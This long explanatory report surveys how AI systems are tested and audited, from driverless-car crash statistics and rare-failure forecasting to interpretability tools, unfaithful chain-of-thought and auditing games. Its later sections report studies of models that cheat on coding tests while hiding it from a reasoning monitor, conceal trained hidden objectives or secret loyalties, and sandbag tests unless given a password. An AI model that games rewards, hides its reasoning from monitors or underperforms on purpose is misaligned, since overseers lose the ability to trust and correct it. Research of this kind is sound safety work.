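In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that answering such questions would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles of driving, depending on the question. Because the fleets of 2016 would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far, they concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before their release.

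Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is nearly the required 275 million miles, and most of it came from carrying passengers. But the record includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human figure of 1.09 also counts deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

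The evidence is already good for more common kinds of crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the sample was small, their crash rate was 4% higher.

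The comparison also depends on where people drive. On surface streets, human drivers in Memphis had fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026). A fleet as safe as Boston's drivers would look very safe compared with the national average. Waymo uses local benchmarks for this reason, but they cannot show how its cars would do elsewhere. Waymo notes that it practically never snows in the areas it compared, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

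### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tests have the same mix of situations as real use. A difference between the two is called a *distribution shift*, and it can make a model less accurate, for instance when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model tested at another site.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculated how wrong testers can be when this happens. In one of his examples, developers test a self-driving car with hardly any snow, and its owner then drives it where it always snows. Two such cars could drive equally well on clear roads even though only one is safe in snow. The share of test drives with snow is ε (epsilon), the number of test drives is m, and the share of drives with snow in real use is δ (delta), which is close to 1 for this owner. L is how much worse the unsafe car does in snow than on clear roads,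 from 0 to 1. If it always fails in snow and never fails otherwise, L is 1.

Srivastava proved that, however the testers estimate a car's risk in use, their average error for at least one of the two cars will be at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the probability that no test drive has snow. In that case the two cars produce the same test results, although their true risks differ by δL. The testers' best guess is the midpoint between the two risks, which is wrong by δL/2 for either car. Srivastava's proof takes a looser step and guarantees only half of that error, δL/4, which is why the formula has a 4.

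Suppose it snows on 1 in 100,000 test drives (ε = 0.00001) but on 1 in 10 drives in use (δ = 0.1), and the faulty car always fails in snow (L = 1). With 10,000 test drives, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, so the error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points. The faulty car would fail on 10% of drives in use but would have about a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. A tester who applied the rule of three to that clean record would put the failure rate below 0.03%.

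The testers would need about 300,000 such drives for a 95% chance of seeing snow at least once. They could also choose to drive somewhere snowy, because this theorem applies only to testers who don't choose their conditions.

Srivastava proved a separate bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε), for testers who choose their own tests. It applies when the inputs that trigger the faulty behaviour are scattered at random, so that choosing tests cleverly does not help to find them. With the numbers above, the bound is only about 0.000002, because randomly scattered inputs are on average as rare in use as in tests. For a fault to be common in use and still hidden from testers who search for it, somebody may need to hold a secret that produces the triggering inputs. Srivastava shows that systems with such faults can exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, much as Goldwasser and colleagues did for backdoors.

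For ordinary faults, then, the difficulty is knowing which conditions to test. Snow is an obvious one for a car. A chatbot might fail with a dialect, a very long conversation or a patient who argues back, and nobody has a complete list. Srivastava also stresses that his bounds describe worst cases and do not show that typical models behave like the faulty car.

In his model, testers with internal access can use a *probe*, a program that reads the system's internal activity and flags when it has entered its "snow" mode. By his formula, a probe that is right 90% of the time in both modes would let testers estimate the risk in use to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 62,000 samples of real use and the same number of test samples. The formula counts every test sample as evidence of how the system behaves in "snow" mode, though only the samples taken in that mode are,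 so the true number needed could be much higher.

The samples of real use also matter more here than the probe. If testers could see which of those drives ended in failure, they would need only about 740 drives for the same precision, and they would not need access to the system's internals. The probe would be most useful where testers can collect real inputs but cannot easily tell whether the outcome was harmful.

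### Crash tests, drug trials and causal theories

Regulators of cars and drugs also have to extrapolate from tests to real use. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators can do so because a causal theory connects the two. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because Newton's laws imply that a slower crash involves smaller forces. In drug trials, researchers choose patients by characteristics such as body weight because pharmacology gives reasons to expect that these affect how patients respond.

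Stanovsky and colleagues argue that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has no such theory. Their example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes test requests, and by accident all the dangerous ones contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A model that refuses every request containing "help" gets a perfect score, but it will tell a child how to build a bomb if the request doesn't contain that word. The researchers conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave in future. They want a human to approve decisions in high-risk uses.

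Drugs with no known mechanism are a good test of this argument. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and pharmacologists still don't agree on how it works. A trial that randomly assigns patients to lithium or a placebo can measure the drug's average effect without a theory of how it works. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain, and say that regulation needs only the best causal theory available.

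But doctors know a good deal about which differences between patients matter. The kidneys remove lithium from the body, so a trial in people with healthy kidneys is a poor guide to the drug's safety in people with kidney disease. Developers have only patchy knowledge of which differences between inputs matter to a neural network. Stanovsky and colleagues mention models that learned to treat any text containing the word "cat" as contradicting whatever statement it was paired with, a flaw no tester would have thought to look for.

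This problem predates deep learning. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that engineers can test a machine under more stress than it will face in use, but software usually has no measurable stress to increase. Software fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of.

Even so, the claim about benchmarks of any size goes too far. If the regulator tested the toy on a random sample of what children say to it, the rule of three would hold without any theory of how the toy works. If one request in 1,000 was a plain demand for something dangerous, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 such demands, and the trick with "help" would fail. The regulator does need a theory to extend the result to people or uses outside the sample, or to someone deliberately looking for a request that works. Random samples also miss rare harms. If none of the 1,500 patients in a medical trial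 has a given side effect, it could still affect up to 1 in 500.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting only passes and failures ignores how close the system came to failing. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request that a chatbot refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given request gets a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*. They estimate it by sending the same request many times, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of a particular harmful answer.

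Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the riskiest requests in the sample, much as hydrologists estimate a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They give each elicitation probability p a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, each tenfold increase in the number of requests often raises the top score by about the same amount. They therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

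For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of requests in a test have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (1 in 10⁶), and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000 (1 in 10⁴). The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could forecast this from 1,000 requests, even if none of them had produced a harmful answer.

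Jones and colleagues tried the method on several Claude models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is crude, but without the forecast, 900 trials with no failures would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 300, which allows almost 300 failures in 90,000 requests. Across all their forecasts of the single riskiest request, they underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

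Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer, which takes little compute but leaves out answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether any request would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

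Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because they needed to check the results. A billion real requests is a million times more than 1,000 test requests, and the straight line may not hold that far. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones, so it would not have caught the car that fails in snow. The researchers suggest taking the same measurements on live traffic, where a developer could watch the highest probabilities rise and step in before a failure occurs.

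## Experiments that look inside models and test what they say about themselves

Counting a model's failures requires only its inputs and outputs. Developers also have white-box access, so they can record the exact number that each unit in the network produces, called its *activation*, while the model writes an answer. Neuroscientists cannot measure a living brain this completely or exactly. Developers can also change any activation and run the model again, but working out what the activations mean is harder.

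### Probes and steering

The simplest tool is a probe, like the one that flags "snow" mode in Srivastava's calculation. Suppose researchers want to detect requests with harmful intent. They run a few thousand harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the activations at one layer. In Gemma 2 9B, a model whose weights Google has published, each word-piece gives a list of 3,584 numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

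p = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that best separate the two kinds of request.

If the probe works, the activations contain information about harmful intent, but the model may not use that information when it generates its reply. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

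*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, illustrates one way to do this. A medical chatbot tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, but when the patient objects that it was only stress, the chatbot gives in, much as the chatbots in the sleep apnoea study did. Researchers could record the activations for statements that hold to an assessment under pressure, subtract those for statements that give way, and add the difference to the chatbot's activations as it writes, a technique called *steering*. If the chatbot then keeps to its advice, the researchers have found something that influences whether it gives in. Barez and colleagues warn that steering often works less well on tasks that differ slightly from the examples used to set it up.

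### Splitting activations into features

Probes detect only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Researchers once hoped to find other concepts by examining one unit at a time, and in image networks they found units that responded to cars or wheels. But most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A model represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is a pattern across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns. A list of 3,584 numbers can hold only 3,584 completely independent patterns but vastly more that overlap slightly, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are active at once.

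A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It converts the activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Its training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and the matrix D is a dictionary that lists the pattern of activations for each feature. A person or another AI model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

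Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes a feature for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating".

### Tracing one answer

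A list of active features still doesn't show which steps the model takes to get from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

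The researchers first built a more readable copy of the model. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers that process the information at each word. The researchers replaced the processing layers with 30 million features trained to imitate those layers. For this sentence, they kept the original model's attention and added correction terms, or *error nodes*, wherever the copy's activations differed from the original's.

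With attention fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection. The researchers drew these contributions as an *attribution graph*, with features as points and contributions as arrows, and removed the parts that had little effect on the answer. They then grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

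In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that made the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and this group together activated features that promoted the word "Austin". The graph also had arrows straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

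This graph describes the copy, so the researchers checked it against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found using a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

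The last result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence. The experiment shows that a step representing the state exists and influences the answer. It does not show how often the model reasons this way, because Lindsey and colleagues chose cases where their method had worked and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist.

Tracing can also reveal steps that the output doesn't show. The researchers had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the 30 million features may not have included one for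 the planned word.

The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What the tools leave out

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured some of what the method misses. They ran a readable copy of a small 18-layer model without any corrections, and its most likely next word matched the original's for 50% of prompts. The test prompts were harder than average because the researchers had left out those on which the original was wrong or was more than 80% sure of the next word. With the corrections, called error nodes, the copy's output always matches because they supply whatever is missing, but nobody can interpret them.

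Even when the copy gives the same output as the original, it may reach that output in a different way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, scoring about 0.8 on a measure where 1 means changes in exactly the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer.

Sometimes the graph leaves out the part of the computation that researchers need to see. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. They could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error nodes. They think this may have happened because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. If so, the method is weakest on unusual inputs, which ordinary testing is also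 most likely to miss.

Because the method keeps attention fixed, its graphs can also miss steps that the model performs through attention. In one example, the model chose B when asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced this choice to features that were active on option B, but could not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because it did so through attention. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases and call their graphs "essentially useless" for them.

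The feature dictionaries may also miss most of a model's concepts. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case 30 million features would be about 3% of them. Nobody has a full list of a real model's concepts to check against, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may be harder or easier to untangle than a language model's activations, but the result is a reason to trust autoencoders less when they are used on real models.

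Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. If researchers train a second autoencoder on the same activations but from different random starting weights, often fewer than half the features recur, according to Barez and colleagues. Common, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. A safety team looking for a rare, dangerous tendency might therefore find a feature for it in one dictionary and not in the next.

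A feature's label can also mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to activate on any word starting with "s" but doesn't activate on "short", because a separate feature does so instead. Someone using the first feature to detect words starting with "s" would miss "short" without any warning.

### Dictionaries compared with simple probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 they reported on whether autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler tools could not. They tested them on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. If autoencoders isolate the concepts a model uses, a detector built from one or a few of their features should respond to harmful intent itself. A linear probe uses all of the activations, so it seemed more likely to rely on accidental differences between the harmful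 and harmless examples.

The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test requests used new *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The test also included requests that only looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

The linear probe gave a random harmful request from the new set a higher score than a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No detector based on a single feature could separate even the requests it was trained on. A detector that combined about 20 features worked well enough on familiar kinds of request but did worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

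Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. They concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field, and gave research on them a lower priority. They added that one task is weak evidence. Harmful intent may be a blend of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single entry for it. The probe's near-perfect score applies to the jailbreaks in the test, and an attacker who knows about the probe could look for wordings that get past it.

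The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. In an early version, only the harmless requests included questions, and the researchers noticed this because a feature for question marks was one of the best detectors of harmlessness. They removed the difference, which probably improved the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

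Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when researchers have no idea what is happening in a model and need hypotheses. He finds that probes and steering do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The Dallas example fits the first case, because the researchers had to discover the intermediate steps before they could test them.

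### False confidence

Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of this research. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception and declares the model safe, even though the mechanism is in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers report how much of the model they examined and limit their conclusions to that part, for example by saying that they found no such mechanism among the 10% of connections with the most influence on the output.

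Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about using their own method in a safety case. They write that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only slight evidence that it was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

The value of a clean result depends on the share of problems the tools catch. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and its tools would find the problem in a quarter of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If the tools find nothing, that chance falls only to 7.7%. With tools that caught nine in ten dangerous models, it would fall to 1.1%. Researchers can estimate the share a tool catches only by trying it on models with known problems.

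A positive finding is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If researchers find a feature that represents deceiving the user, and the model becomes honest when they suppress it, they have learned something important about the model even if 70% of it remains unexplored.

### Whether anyone will fully understand a large model

Researchers have worked out in detail how some very small networks work. One had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Without being programmed to do so, it converts each number into an angle and combines the angles using rules from trigonometry, such as cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b.

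Explanations of slightly harder cases have been less settled. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks that had learned group operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. In 2023 researchers published an explanation of the networks' method. In 2024 another group argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation that included them. All three groups had examined the networks closely and run experiments on them. Barez and colleagues point out that several explanations can fit all the available evidence.

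Amodei is still optimistic about large models. In April 2025 he wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also worried that AI was improving so fast that this would come too late. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that current methods still explain only a fraction of model behaviour and that the most detailed methods are impractical for the largest models. Building a readable copy like the one in the Dallas example can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights.

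Nanda once held a view close to Amodei's, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* he disputes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. His team has turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses problems that matter for safety and on which researchers can measure progress today, then uses whichever method works best, including methods that don't look inside the model.

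Supporters of what Barez and colleagues call *ambitious interpretability* reply that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure. They want to reverse-engineer models completely and to measure progress by whether the proposed mechanism, run by itself, reproduces the model's behaviour. They accept that current tools fall far short of this goal.

Other critics doubt that there is a compact explanation to find. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that machine learning, like evolution, picks out whatever works, whether or not it is understandable. He calls some processes *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. If a network is irreducible in this way, one could follow every calculation in it and still have no general explanation of why it succeeds. Chris Olah, who pioneered this research and works on it at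 Anthropic, has raised the more practical worry that most features might be too rare to identify with any feasible amount of data.

Wolfram's argument is a reason to expect that some of a model's behaviour has no short explanation, but it doesn't show how much. The Dallas and rhyming examples show that some behaviour does have a short explanation. A complete account of a large model would have to be long in any case, because it would have to include the enormous number of facts the model has memorised. But people can understand any page of an encyclopaedia, even though the whole is long. AI systems already label millions of features, so no person would need to read the whole account.

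Wolfram also expects that forcing networks to be understandable would make them less powerful. Researchers are in effect testing this by training networks in which most weights are zero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the mechanisms easier to follow. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether such designs can lead to complete understanding.

The theorems about verification don't imply that a model's mechanism must stay unknown, so this gap might close. But Barez and colleagues mention that it could widen if developers publish or deploy their detection methods, because sufficiently capable models may then learn to represent information in forms those methods cannot read.

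### Asking a model to explain itself

Asking a model why it gave an answer is much easier than looking inside it, and anyone with an account can do so. Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's explanation of how it did a simple sum with how it actually did it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other determining that the last digit had to be 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

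People explain addition that way, and the training data must contain many such explanations. Barez and colleagues call this *confabulation*, meaning that the model produces a plausible explanation that doesn't match its computation. Training rewards fluent and helpful text but doesn't check explanations against the activations.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which could be more informative, because the model wrote the steps first and they can affect the result. But the written steps can mislead too. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned having got 4. The model could not work out that cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5, and confirmed the user's answer. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from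 the user's 4 to get the 0.8. (The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.)

Someone reading the reasoning would have seen an ordinary calculation with a wrong number in it, and only the graph showed where that number came from.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what drove the answer

Researchers can also test written reasoning without looking inside the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and an honest account of its reasoning should have included the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

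The researchers then trained models on tasks in which a similar hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to give that answer almost every time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned the hint in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

This design is useful because the researchers supplied the hint and so know what drove the answer. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that mattered. The results don't give a general rate of omission, because the hints were artificial and a model can often answer the questions used without writing anything down. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. A model that has to keep track of 20 intermediate results will probably have to write some of them down, where a monitor can read them.

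Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a coding model that cheated in training, for instance by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, and a second model that read the reasoning caught much of the cheating. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. At first it cheated less. With more training it went back to cheating often but no longer wrote about it, and the second model missed most of the cases.

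The penalty was meant to reduce cheating, but a model could also avoid it by cheating without mentioning the cheating. The experiment shows that training can produce this behavior. It doesn't show how often this happens at other companies, where outsiders usually can't tell which penalties developers used. A developer that wants to use a model's reasoning as evidence therefore has a reason not to penalize the model for what it writes there.

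### Training models to admit cheating

Another approach is to reward honesty separately from the quality of the answer. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Joglekar and colleagues had a model write a "confession" after each answer, listing its instructions and stating whether it had followed them. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and an admission never reduced the reward for the answer. The researchers tested the model on tasks that tempted it to cheat or break instructions. On average, the model misbehaved without admitting it in about 4% of cases.

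This figure is encouraging, but it is low partly because the model often did nothing wrong. If a model misbehaves in 10% of all cases and hides it in 4% of all cases, it hides 40% of its misbehaviour. The grader also has to identify what the model did, so the experiment covers only the kinds of cheating that the grader can recognise.

Barez and colleagues report similar results for models that researchers had given hidden objectives. Once trained to disclose these objectives, the models could report them with high accuracy. Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that some failures of self-explanation come from current training methods and are not permanent limits on what a model can report.

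But an admission is still an output, so Mahran's result about concealed abilities applies to it too. Barez and colleagues cite findings that models can contradict themselves when researchers rephrase a question and may tend to confirm whatever the question suggests. If a user asks "Did you ignore my instructions?", a model that followed them might still say yes.

### Experiments on introspection

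None of these experiments settles whether a model can detect anything about its own activations. A model might describe itself correctly only because its training data included text about language models, or because it can use its own earlier output as input.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who also led the tracing work, found a way to separate these possibilities. He first recorded the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters. Then, in an unrelated conversation, he told a Claude model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to its activations. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model he tested, sometimes replied that it did and named the concept, describing the capital-letters pattern as related to loudness or shouting.

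The model reported an injected thought before it had written anything about loudness, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. It also almost never reported a thought when nothing had been injected, so it was not simply agreeing with the suggestion in the question. But even with the best layer and strength, it succeeded only about 20% of the time. When the injection was too weak, the model usually failed to detect it, and when it was too strong, the model's answers became garbled.

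In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. If he had also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for writing it. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations, which is a kind of introspection, but the reason it gave was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

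Claude 3.5 Haiku has a simpler mechanism that concerns its own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues found features that represent being unable to answer. These features are active by default, and the names of famous people suppress them. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but not when asked about an invented "Michael Batkin". The researchers could make it answer about Batkin too by changing these features. They also traced a real error to this mechanism. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people, apparently because the researcher's name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features.

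## Experiments that measure how well auditors and tests find known flaws

Researchers estimate how often an audit would catch a problem by planting a flaw in a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. The auditors' success rate is the share of planted flaws they find. A fair test also includes models with no planted flaw, because otherwise an auditor who called every model faulty would get a perfect score.

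### Flaws planted in medical prediction models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on the records of a large trial to predict how stroke patients would fare over six months, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup defined by features such as age and blood pressure, so that a patient with a 50% risk got a prediction of 27%. Another treated a known risk factor as protective. In the third, the predicted risk changed abruptly at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age.

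The auditor was OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It could submit descriptions of patients and read the predictions, but it could not look inside the models, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It audited each flawed copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same copy.

It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these failures described real but small irregularities. However, 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that was not in the model. A hospital that commissioned such an audit would have to test every report before acting on it.

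A program that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 flaws, but they knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it. GPT-6 Astra did not know which kinds to look for, so its test was closer to a real audit. The prediction models were also much easier to explore than a chatbot, because each patient is described by only 25 variables.

### Hidden objectives and habits in chatbots

The best-known experiment of this kind on a language model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025). The researchers trained a model to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams of auditors discovered this objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing the objective.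 The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages. This suggests that access mattered, but with four teams and one model, the difference could also have come from skill or luck.

Human teams cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and in most versions had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

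| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers already begun for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering of the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best versions, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same tools worked no better than ordinary chat, and in many audits the agent hardly used them. Steering towards honesty made the audits worse because the audited models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

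Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. Among models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points.

Sometimes the tool found the evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model wrote programs that faked correct solutions to impossible coding problems. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when it came out in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use more of the evidence the tools find. Their scoring was also lenient, because an auditor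 could get credit for one right guess among nine wrong ones, which is finding the flaw only in a weak sense. All 56 models had flaws, so the experiment could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms on clean models.

Behaviours that appear only in special circumstances are harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to be loyal to one party, and auditors who could see only inputs and outputs missed the loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured. Even then, the evidence was unclear, because the trained models behaved loyally in 40% to 70% of 20 conversations each, while one model without this training gave answers that looked loyal in 70%.

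### Models that hide an ability

*Sandbagging* means performing below one's true ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

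The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly identifying all three honest models as sandbaggers. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 models correctly on average.

The red team had trained its sandbagging models to answer as a real, weaker model would. Mahran proved that no test of inputs and outputs can expose such an imitation if it is perfect. Probes worked better than reading transcripts, but they also reacted to the odd habits.

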